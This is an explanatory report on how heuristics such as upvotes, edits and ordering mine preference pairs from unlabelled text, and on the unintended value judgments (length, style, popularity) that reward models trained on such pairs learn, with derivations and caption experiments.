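# Hidden value judgments in heuristics that mine preference pairs from unlabelled text

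## How a text is marked as better without a judge

A preference pair is two texts for the same prompt, one marked "better" (the chosen text) and the other "worse" (the rejected text). Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on large numbers of these pairs to steer the models toward answers people prefer. Usually a person reads both texts and picks one. Some methods instead infer the mark from something that happened to the text: readers voted it up, an editor restored it, it came later in a conversation, or it agreed with the model's other answers. Such a rule is called a heuristic, and the pairs it produces are called mined pairs. Because nobody compares the two texts for training, nobody has to decide what "better" means, and the pairs may contain hidden value judgments, meaning that they reward properties nobody decided to reward, such as length or agreement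 with a majority.

Leaving out the judge is appealing mostly because it costs less. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training models from human feedback, treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. Deliveries take roughly six weeks, and much of the early batches is wasted. Mined pairs cost almost nothing by comparison. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, produced 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on a single processor core by corrupting image captions from the web.

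### From pairs to a trained model

Developers often turn the pairs into a reward model first. This is typically a language model with one extra output layer, which gives a text a single number, its score. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about how comparisons relate to scores. If text A has score $r_A$ and text B has score $r_B$, the chance that a judge prefers A is

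$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every text changes nothing. As Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, points out, the formula is a useful approximation that worked in early systems and stuck. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice:

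$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

With equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen text leads by two points, the formula gives it an 88% chance of winning and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The formula uses the two texts and which one was chosen, but not who made the choice or why. Any property that separates chosen texts from rejected ones can help lower the loss.

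Developers can then use the finished reward model to select answers or to train the language model that writes them (the policy). In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early assistant, describes doing this mostly with N = 16. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on its best-scoring answers, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

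Direct preference optimisation, which dates from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets how closely the policy must stay to that copy. The expression is again the Bradley-Terry loss, with the change in an answer's probability used as its score. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert regards the method as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one, though the open model Olmo 3 still used it in November 2025. Whichever method a developer uses, training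 takes the marks on the pairs as given.

### What "unlabelled" means

"Unlabelled" here means that no one compared the texts for training. People may still have judged them for other reasons, for example by voting on an answer on a question-and-answer site or editing an encyclopedia article. The voter wanted to thank someone or move a useful answer up the page, and the editor wanted to repair the article. Neither set out to tell an AI developer which of two texts a model should imitate.

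Two other ways to reduce the need for human raters don't fit this description. A developer can ask a second language model to judge the pair or, where the task allows it, have a program check the answers and prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. Outsiders can inspect the criterion in the judging model's prompt or the test's code, whereas with a heuristic they have only the event used to mark one text as better.

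Sometimes a text is marked as better without any human act directed at either text. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Fan and others, who trained a reward model on web pages. The chosen text was the real continuation of a passage, and the rejected texts were continuations taken from other passages. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) counts agreement among a model's own sampled answers as another source of reward.

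### Four premises

To get from an event to the mark "better", every heuristic needs the same chain of reasoning:

1. Something happened to text A that did not happen to text B.
2. It happened because A was found better.
3. "Better" there has the sense that developers want of an AI model.
4. Nothing else differs systematically between A-texts and B-texts.

The event that marks one text as better is usually on record, but its absence for the other text is harder to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider users who copy a model's answer, and write the observation as a product, $Y = Y^* \cdot T$. $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the answer, $T$ is 1 if the user was disposed to act on it, and a copy ($Y = 1$) requires both. A missing copy can therefore mean that the user disliked the answer or that people seldom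 copy that sort of text. Users paste factual answers into documents but rarely copy conversation, even when they enjoyed it. A rule that counts every uncopied answer as disliked would mark down conversational answers that users liked. Wang and colleagues tested their correction on existing ratings to which they had added a simulated tendency to act, so their experiments bear on whether the confusion can be corrected, but not on how large it is among real users.

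Papers seldom state the causal premise that A's quality caused what happened to it. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a way of adapting a model to one user from that user's follow-up messages, is an exception. It assumes that after a message containing feedback, the user's expected satisfaction is higher with the next response than with the last one. It also notes that this can fail in a given conversation because the model may misunderstand the feedback, the follow-up may continue the task rather than correct anything, or the user's goals may change. Such an assumption can hold on average and still give a poor training signal. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used follow-up messages from two large collections of real conversations and found that the content of the feedback improved a model on short, human-designed questions but not on longer and more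 complex ones. Economists had a similar concern long before language models. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, traces it to Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that what people choose is not the same as what they prefer.

Even if the voters or editors did find A better, they may have meant "better" in a sense that a developer does not want. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines the wanted sense as helpful, honest and harmless. Its criteria for honesty include that a model claiming 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Readers who vote on comments don't have to reward that kind of accuracy, and may well prefer a commenter who sounds sure.

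An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how the last premise can fail. They trained a reward model on pairs of captions for the same image, with a human's caption as the chosen text and a model's as the rejected one. Human captions also differ from machine captions in length and style. The reward model scored 0.36 on a benchmark of image-and-text comparisons, which is below chance, and in every best-of-N test it picked the caption that described more things absent from the image. To fix this, they made pairs by changing a single fact in a caption, such as turning a red fence blue, which kept the author, length and style the same. Some of their other alterations still shortened the rejected caption, by about 5% on a third of the pairs.

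The premises can fail in ways that produce random or systematic errors. If A sometimes did better than B by luck, the labelling errors are random, and a larger dataset will tend to average them out. If A-texts are regularly longer than B-texts, more data will instead strengthen the model's learned preference for longer texts.

### Preference model pre-training, 2021

Askell and colleagues, then at Anthropic, applied heuristics of this kind to more than eight million pairs. Human comparisons are expensive, so datasets of them are small. To work around this, they proposed an extra training stage, which they named preference model pre-training (a preference model is another name for a reward model). After ordinary training on text, the model trained on millions of mined pairs, and then on thousands to tens of thousands of comparisons made for the purpose. They ran the extra stage on models from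 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

The pairs came from three public sources. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million training pairs. Each answer scored $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it; answers with a negative vote count scored −1. Each pair consisted of two answers to the same question that had different scores. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that were identical up to the final comment. The thread whose final comment had more upvotes was the better one. The researchers removed comments by bots and kept only the forums they believed had the best data, including explainlikeimfive, changemyview and malefashionadvice. Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs, taken from edits whose comments said they reverted "suspected vandalism". The section after the edit was treated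 as better than the section before it.

In an invented example of the arithmetic, someone asks on Stack Exchange how to undo a change in a program. Answer A is a one-line command with 30 upvotes. Answer B explains what went wrong and has 9 upvotes, and the asker accepted it.

- Answer A: $\log_2(31) \approx 4.95$, which rounds to 5.
- Answer B: $\log_2(10) \approx 3.32$, which rounds to 3, plus 1 for acceptance, which makes 4.

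A becomes the chosen text and B the rejected one. If A had received 20 upvotes, it would also have scored 4, and the two answers could not have formed a pair. The formula counts the approval of the one person who had the problem as about equal to a doubling of the votes, so here the voters outweigh the asker. Weighting approval this way is a judgment about whose opinion counts. The votes are a matter of record, but calling A better also assumes that the voters weighed both answers on their merits, that what pleased them is what an assistant owes the person asking, and that, across millions of such pairs, short answers do not collect votes for reasons unrelated to quality.

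Before training, the researchers usually converted each ranked pair into two simpler ones by putting the word GOOD or BAD in front of each text. If A ranked above B, the model had to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A" and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". In this binarised form, the model judges each text separately instead of comparing the two directly.

Models that first trained on mined pairs needed fewer purpose-made pairs to reach a given accuracy. The tests covered summaries ranked by human workers, HellaSwag (a multiple-choice task on plausible continuations), and five sets of ethical judgments. With 500 purpose-made pairs, the gain was significant for models above about a billion parameters, while small models did not appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. These results support using mined pairs before purpose-made ones, but they are little evidence that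 mined pairs can replace them, because every model went on to train on purpose-made comparisons, which could overwrite some of what it had learned from the votes.

Binarised pairs also transferred better than ranked ones, by 5% on average at 500 pairs and by 2% at 5,000. This surprised some of the researchers, since a reward model is supposed to learn a ranking. They suggested that a model trained on ranked pairs learns the order of its source, then has to unlearn it where the new task orders texts differently. They tested this on a toy problem with 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order. Models first learned a scrambled version of the order and then the true one. They learned more slowly as the scrambling increased, and past a certain point they did worse than models with no earlier training. Simple good-or-bad labels performed about as well as a moderately scrambled order. This makes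 the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it was the cause on real text. If it was, the third premise failed in the original study, since voters' ranking of the answers was partly wrong for the tasks that mattered, and the cruder labels helped because they preserved less of that ranking.

Another result, from an appendix, bears on the fourth premise. When the researchers trained a model on mined pairs with the preference loss alone, it transferred poorly and typically ended up worse than if they had skipped the stage. Adding ordinary language modelling on the chosen text improved it. They suspected that the preference loss alone leads a model to "trivial" features such as text length or the frequency of certain words. This is a hypothesis, but it is an early sign that the model learned something besides quality from the pairs.

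They also tried a variant that kept the upvoted Reddit text as the chosen one but, instead of using votes to pick the rejected text, used one written by a model with about 3 billion parameters. Models trained on these pairs did significantly better on HellaSwag and somewhat better on summaries, with mixed results on ethics. The researchers cautioned that the variant may simply have taught the models to recognise machine writing, since all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries are machine-written, while the ethics sets contain no machine-written text. Recognising machine writing could raise scores on the first two tests without making the models better at judging quality.

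Anthropic kept the extra training stage for its 2022 assistant, before training on the human-feedback data. *WorldPM* (2025) compared pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora.

### The missing instructions

Raters work from written instructions. Lambert describes the instructions OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which spend pages explaining how to rank answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Anyone can read such instructions and object to them. Mined pairs have no such instructions, and the nearest equivalent is a line of code that compares two vote counts.

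This report restates each heuristic as the instruction a paid rater would have to follow to mark the same texts as better. The people who built the datasets never gave these instructions, and some would no doubt say they intended something else. A rater could follow most of the instructions by checking a vote count or a timestamp, without reading either text.

| Heuristic | What happened to the chosen text | Instruction to a paid rater |
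|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | More readers voted for it | "Prefer whatever more people voted for." |
| Edits and drafts | Someone put it in place of an earlier version | "Prefer whichever version came later." |
| Order | It followed in the document or the conversation | "Prefer whatever came next." |
| Self-consistency | It matched most of the model's other answers to the question | "Prefer the answer that the model gives most often." |

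## What a reward model learns from mined pairs

A reward model receives only the texts, not the vote counts, edit histories or posting times that determine which text is labelled as preferred. Training can therefore lower the loss only by linking the label to something in the words. A paid rater who had to prefer whichever text got more votes would at least know that votes were the criterion.

### What makes a value judgment hidden

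A property of texts, such as containing a joke, is a hidden value judgment of a dataset if nobody decided to reward it but it is more common among chosen texts than rejected ones. This difference must also persist no matter how many pairs the heuristic produces.

Random label noise, such as a voter's misclick, does not fit this definition, because it falls equally on texts with and without jokes.

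A hidden value judgment is similar to a spurious correlation, but not the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which describes a way to make reward models ignore irrelevant features, distinguishes causal attributes, which make an answer better or worse, from spurious ones, which can vary without affecting its quality. Hidden value judgments can involve either kind. Voters may upvote an answer because they enjoy its joke, even though the developer of a medical assistant never chose to reward humour. Upvoted answers may also be more courteous, which most developers would welcome, though none of them asked for it. Calling a correlation spurious requires a view of what quality is, while calling a value judgment hidden only requires knowing what people decided.

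If a developer wrote the guideline "prefer answers with a joke" and paid raters followed it, the resulting pairs might be identical to the mined ones, and so would the reward model trained on them. Only the record of what people decided would differ. Inspecting the trained model can reveal that it rewards jokes, but not whether anyone intended it to.

### Why every systematic difference earns a reward

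Write $p(y)$ for the probability that text $y$ turns up as the chosen text of a pair, and $q(y)$ for the probability that it turns up as the rejected one, for a given prompt. Assume for now that the two texts in a pair are independent draws. Any two texts $a$ and $b$ can then meet in two ways. With probability $p(a)q(b)$, $a$ is the chosen text and $b$ the rejected one, and with probability $p(b)q(a)$ it is the other way round. If $\delta = s(a) - s(b)$ is the difference between their scores, these meetings contribute

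$$p(a)q(b)\log(1+e^{-\delta}) + p(b)q(a)\log(1+e^{\delta})$$

to the average Bradley-Terry loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives

$$\sigma(\delta) = \frac{p(a)q(b)}{p(a)q(b)+p(b)q(a)}$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance that $a$ wins equals the share of meetings that $a$ does win. Solving for $\delta$,

$$\delta = \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

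The right-hand side is one quantity computed for $a$ minus the same quantity computed for $b$. A single scoring rule therefore fits every pair of texts at once:

$$s^*(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + C$$

The constant $C$ is arbitrary, because only differences between scores matter. A text scores high if it is more typical of the chosen texts than of the rejected ones, for whatever reason, since the formula has no term for quality.

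Suppose jokes occur in 30% of chosen texts and 20% of rejected ones, and the texts are otherwise alike. The reward model gives a text with a joke a score of $\log(0.3/0.2) \approx 0.41$ and a text without one $\log(0.7/0.8) \approx -0.13$. The joke therefore adds about 0.54 points, which gives a text with a joke a 63% chance of being preferred to an otherwise equal text without one.

A reward model can learn to favour jokes even if no voter cared about them. In a hypothetical forum, early answers collect more votes because more people see them. People who answer quickly also joke more, so 40% of early answers contain a joke, compared with 10% of late ones. If two thirds of the chosen answers and one third of the rejected answers are early, jokes appear in 30% of the chosen texts and 20% of the rejected ones. The best possible model that had the time of posting in its input would give every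 early answer the same score, whether or not it contained a joke. Without the time of posting, the model would score answers with jokes higher because they are more likely to be early.

The size of the reward also has little to do with the percentage-point difference between chosen and rejected texts. If 60% of chosen texts and 50% of rejected texts were correct, the reward for correctness would be 0.41 points, less than for the joke, although the gap is again ten percentage points. The reward for a catchphrase in 2% of chosen texts and 1% of rejected ones would be 0.70 points. Whether rewards of this size matter depends on how hard a developer optimises against them.

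Random noise, by contrast, only shrinks these numbers. If 10% of the marks flipped by accident, the joke would still get about 0.43 points, and a property equally common on both sides would still get none.

Two answers from one discussion thread are not independent draws. When judges or votes sort a pair of candidates, the best score depends on which texts were paired as well as on $p$ and $q$, as Li and colleagues point out. For a single yes-or-no property, the pairing can change the size of the reward considerably but not its direction. If jokes are ten percentage points more common among chosen texts, the pairs in which only the chosen text contains a joke must outnumber the opposite pairs by ten percentage points. Suppose humorous threads attract humorous answers, so that both texts contain jokes in 15% of pairs. Then only the chosen text contains a joke in another 15%, and only the rejected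 text in 5%. The reward for a joke is now $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ points, twice the earlier figure, even though the overall frequencies are the same.

Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula would not help. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, ask why a formula built for matching players in games should suit comparisons of answers, and consider ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative. But a classifier trained on equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts gives $y$ a probability of $p(y)/(p(y)+q(y))$ of being a chosen text, whose log-odds are $\log(p(y)/q(y))$, the same score as before. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, deliberately use a reward model this way, to measure how one policy differs from another and steer training towards a target policy. That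 works well if a developer has picked the target on purpose, but with mined pairs the target is whoever happened to write the chosen texts.

### A test on image captions

Li and colleagues, whose edited image captions came up earlier, proved a version of the log-ratio result in October 2026 and checked some of its consequences. For an unusually simple reward model, they froze Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text, and averaged its internal state at an intermediate layer over the words of a caption to get a vector $h$. The score is $w \cdot h$, and training adjusts only the weights $w$, called the head. The 2-billion-parameter version has just 2,048 of these weights. The chosen texts were captions from the web, and the rejected ones were mostly altered copies. On the 32-billion-parameter version, the head matched or beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three benchmarks of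 preference judgments, so it did learn something useful from these mined pairs.

Training went in batches of eight pairs, and the loss compared each of the eight chosen captions with all eight rejected ones. Proposition 1 covers the 56 comparisons out of 64 in which the two captions come from different pairs. For these, the best score is

$$s^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{q} + C$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scale, 0.1 in the experiments. The proof assumes that a model can give any text any score, that the chosen and rejected captions are independent draws, and that any text that can occur on one side can also occur on the other.

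Each assumption fails somewhere in the study. A linear head can't represent every possible score. The remaining eight comparisons pair a caption with an altered copy of itself, so those draws are not independent. In a small calculation with two captions, Li and colleagues found that including such comparisons reduced the best score gap from $\log 16$ to $\log 11$ without changing its direction. The overlap assumption fails because some rejected captions belong to a different image and never occur as the chosen caption for this one. The ratio is then zero and its logarithm has no finite value. Training can keep lowering the loss by widening the score gap between the two kinds of text, and only a penalty on large weights limits this. Any mined dataset would have the same problem if some feature appeared only in the chosen texts or only in the rejected ones.

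For the linear head itself, Li and colleagues derived a corollary. Let $d = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$ be the difference between the two texts' vectors, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty on large weights. In the simplest case, setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives

$$w^* = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta\, w^* \cdot d)\; d\right]$$

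The best weights point along a weighted average of the differences between chosen and rejected texts. Each difference is weighted in proportion to $\sigma(-\beta\, w^* \cdot d)$, the probability that the head assigns to the wrong order, so pairs that it already ranks correctly with confidence add little. The head rewards any feature that chosen texts have more of in this weighted average. The optimiser used in the experiments does not minimise exactly this objective, so the corollary explains the trained heads but does not predict their exact weights.

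In one experiment, the choice of training pairs affected which tasks a reward model did well on. Li and colleagues ranked their pairs by how far the alteration lowered the score from CLIP, an older model that rates how well a text fits an image. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drop and another on the quarter with the smallest, 15,000 pairs each. The two heads scored almost the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of human preferences, with .597 for the large-drop head and .603 for the small-drop head. But on 749 comparisons that test whether a judge notices hallucination, meaning claims about things absent from the image, the large-drop head scored 72.0% and the small-drop head 78.4%. On reasoning questions, the large-drop head did better, scoring 63.4% to the other's 56.8%.

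It is less clear which property of the pairs caused the gap. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the alteration came after that point and left the CLIP score unchanged. Li and colleagues drew the pairs with the smallest score drop from this group, so the two sets also differed in how late in the caption the alteration came. This makes it harder to attribute the gap to the size of the score drop, but it hardly weakens the main point, since nobody set out to reward either property.

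The most direct test of the log-ratio result is the reward model mentioned earlier, which learned to prefer human captions to a model's and scored .36 on the same benchmark. Its training pairs made the ratio high for anything typical of human writing, but the benchmark compares answers written by models, where preferring human-sounding text worked against choosing the correct answer. When this reward model picked the best of 16 captions, 41% to 43% of its picks mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 37% to 41% of random picks. Li and colleagues also trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen texts were the captioning model's own captions and the rejected texts were altered copies of them. It scored .689, so machine-written text in the pairs did no harm as long as both sides had the same author.

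The reward heads learned preferences about length even though most of the alterations preserved it. After training on pairs made in the same way, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model scored .998 on the benchmark's safety and bias questions, and the head on the 8-billion-parameter model scored .187. In repeated runs, the correlation between score and length was −0.57 for the smaller model and +0.44 for the larger one, so one head favoured short answers and the other long ones. The safety and bias questions mostly measured this preference. Excluding them and one other category reverses the ranking of the two heads, with the smaller model's score going from .708 to .602 and the larger model's from .659 to .658. The length preferences probably came from comparing captions across images. Altering a caption without changing its length doesn't remove length differences between captions of different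 images, and nothing in the loss sets the reward for length to zero.

The heads also learned a narrower notion of quality than their benchmark scores suggest. They ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but could not tell which of 16 real captions was the most truthful. One reason is that the log-ratio measures how much a text differs from an altered caption, not how wrong it is. When Li and colleagues retrained the head on the captioning model's own successes and failures, which a program had sorted, the share of selected captions that mentioned absent objects fell to 5.1 points below that of the model's default captions. The head's accuracy on the benchmark that includes the hallucination test dropped from .679 to .615.

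All these experiments use images and captions, and nearly all of them use a linear head on a frozen model. But the proof of Proposition 1 doesn't depend on the data being images, so it would also apply to forum answers that met its assumptions. Training a reward model for text usually updates all its weights, which should let it fit the log-ratio, including its unwanted parts, more closely than a linear head can.

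### When an irrelevant feature earns nothing

Under some conditions, a feature has no effect on the score. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on continuations of web pages. Li and colleagues credit them with an invariance theorem about nuisance features, which are features that should not affect the reward. The theorem gives the weight of such a feature in the best unrestricted score, and Proposition 1 restates it for the caption experiments.

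The log-ratio shows where that weight comes from. Split a text into its content $c$ and a nuisance feature $n$, such as length. Then

$$\log\frac{p(c,n)}{q(c,n)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)} + \log\frac{p(n\mid c)}{q(n\mid c)}$$

The last term is the reward due to the nuisance feature. It is zero for every text only if, within each kind of content, the feature has the same distribution among chosen and rejected texts.

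A reward model can learn a preference about a feature even when that feature is equally common in the chosen and rejected texts, as Li and colleagues show with a small table of probabilities. To apply their numbers to a forum, suppose half of the chosen answers and half of the rejected ones state a fact, and the rest explain something. Among the chosen answers, 80% of the factual ones are short and 80% of the explanations are long. Among the rejected answers, both proportions are 20%. Half of the answers in each group are therefore short, so a check of average length would find no difference. Yet the reward model scores a short factual answer $\log 16 \approx 2.8$ points above a long one, and a long explanation above a short one by the same amount. Nobody decided on these preferences, though many people would agree with them.

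Giving both texts in every pair the same length doesn't guarantee that the reward model will ignore length. The loss then never compares a long text with a short one, so it leaves the reward for length undetermined. The trained model can favour long or short texts, depending on its initial weights and what else it learned.

The same cancellation can also remove properties that developers want. Suppose 90% of the captions in a collection are accurate, whatever the topic, and the rejected text is always the caption of some other image. Accuracy is then equally common among chosen and rejected captions, so it doesn't affect the best score, which depends only on how strongly a caption's topic is associated with the image. An accurate and an inaccurate caption about the right topic therefore score the same. If the rejected text is instead a copy of the caption with its accuracy reversed, accurate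 captions score $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ points higher, even though one original caption in ten was inaccurate. In the experiments, a reward model trained only against captions of other images reached 99% accuracy on pairs of that kind and .559 on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's .563.

### The alternatives behind a choice

So far the marks have been taken as they come. The argument from an act to a mark has a difficulty of its own, which researchers in robotics met when they tried to infer people's goals from behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose reading every informative act as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, which the observer often has to guess. A second ingredient, the grounding function $\psi$, translates each option into the behaviour it stands for. The chance of choosing option $c^*$ is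 then

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward that the person has in mind and $\beta$ here measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If someone switches a robot off, the options are to switch it off or to do nothing, and the act is evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

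The denominator contains every option the person passed over, so the same act can support different conclusions depending on what those options were. Jeon and colleagues describe a person who pushes a robot arm onto a better path. If the only options were the old path and the new one, the push shows that the new one is better, but if the person could have chosen any correction, it shows that this correction beats all the others, which is a much stronger claim. They warn that an observer who guesses the options wrongly may infer the wrong reward.

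Heuristics for mining preference pairs implicitly guess which options people were choosing between. A rule that turns two vote counts into a pair, for example, treats each voter as having chosen between the two answers. But someone who upvoted answer A before B existed chose only between upvoting A and moving on. That vote is evidence that A was worth a click, but it is no evidence about B. It is also unclear what an upvote means, since it might stand for "more answers like this one" or merely "thanks".

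The caption experiments show how much the rejected texts can affect a trained model. The pairs that led to a score of .36 used human captions as the chosen texts, as did the ordinary recipe, which scored .682 on the same underlying model with 15,000 pairs. The two sets of pairs differed only in the kind of text that was rejected.

### Pooling people who disagree

Interpreting each choice correctly doesn't settle how to combine choices by different people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or which criterion applied. The time of posting in the joke example is also hidden context.

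Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of customers who are poor and inconveniences the other 80% by one point. The average benefit is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points. But the information wins only 20% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ lower than the alternative's. The model would learn the same rewards if the poor customers gained a thousand points each, because a comparison records which text someone preferred but not by how much.

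With more than two texts, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all texts, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers $a$ to $b$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any text any score, and text pairs drawn uniformly at random.

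Borda count has the well-known weakness that removing a losing answer can change which answer wins, and this matters for mined pairs. Suppose 60% of readers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70%, so B wins. Without C, which every reader ranks below B, A wins by 60 to 40. The choice of which answers a heuristic compares can therefore decide which one the model scores highest, even if every reader's preferences stay the same.

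Pooling is not always harmful. If people's disagreements are distributed the same way across all the texts, as with independent noise that has an ordinary distribution, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that giving full weight to strong feelings would let a small group with extreme preferences dominate. But they proved that no method using only such comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case, however much data it has.

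Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling with Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on these pairs, then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness pairs preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of the prompts, and the one trained on the harmlessness pairs for 3.7%. The model trained on both preferred it for 25.1%, a compromise that neither group of raters had asked for. Askell and colleagues' eight million mined pairs mixed criteria in a similar way, since they combined votes from two sites and reverted vandalism from a third under a single label. Siththaranjan and colleagues could train on each criterion separately because Anthropic's data recorded which one raters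 had used. Vote counts don't allow this, because they add together votes cast for different reasons without recording the reasons.

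## Upvotes: treating the popular text as better

Forums record which answers their readers liked, so a developer can create a preference pair by comparing two vote counts. The simplest rule prefers whichever of two replies to the same post has more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). *WorldPM*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, applied this rule to two replies drawn at random from each post, requiring only that their net votes differ. On Stack Exchange, it counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. In the 2021 pre-training study, acceptance counted for about as much as doubling the votes, so for an answer with 100 votes it was worth about 100 extra votes rather than one.

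Most forum posts cannot produce a pair. On Stack Exchange, most have only one reply, and many replies have no upvotes, so the pairs come from questions that attracted some attention.

Some researchers also require a minimum margin. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, kept only Reddit pairs in which the chosen comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the rejected one. *WorldPM* tested the effect of margins by grouping Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes and training a model on each group. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference judgments, the model trained on differences of one or two votes scored 79.9% and the one trained on differences of eleven or more scored 85.2%. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the order was reversed, with 75.2% for the smallest differences and 71.1% for the largest. If small leads were mostly luck,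 the model trained on the largest differences should have scored higher on both. Perhaps a lead of one or two votes on Stack Exchange is already fairly reliable. Errors in the votes may also be systematic, in which case a wider margin would not remove them.

*VPO* (2024) describes a training method that uses vote counts to set how strongly a model should prefer one text to the other. A lead of 500 votes to 5 then counts for more than a lead of 6 to 5, so anything that inflates popular comments' totals also has more influence.

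### Requiring the winner to come later

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta released in 2022, uses timing as well as score to identify the preferred comment. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment counts as preferred if it is the newer of the two and still has the higher score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists the dataset as human-labelled, alongside others whose raters compared two answers, so a developer choosing from that list could easily miss that nobody compared these comments for training.

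Older comments have had more time to collect votes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains the time condition as a guard against this bias. If the later comment has more votes, the reason can't be that it was visible for longer.

But the condition also introduces a new systematic difference, because the chosen comment is now the later one in every pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of later comments refer to other people's answers ("as others have said"), compared with 4% of earlier ones, and that voters don't care either way. By the log-ratio result, the reward for such a reference is

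$$\log\frac{0.12}{0.04} - \log\frac{0.88}{0.96} \approx 1.19$$

points. A reward model would give a comment with the phrase a 77% chance of beating an otherwise equal comment without it. An AI model answering a question alone has no other answers to refer to. The condition also discards every pair that the earlier comment won, including those it won because it was better.

The condition also does not equalise how many people read each comment. Reddit usually shows highly voted comments first, so a few early votes can move a comment up the page, where more readers will see it. A later comment that reaches the top as traffic peaks may have more readers than an older one further down.

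### WorldPM's fifteen million pairs

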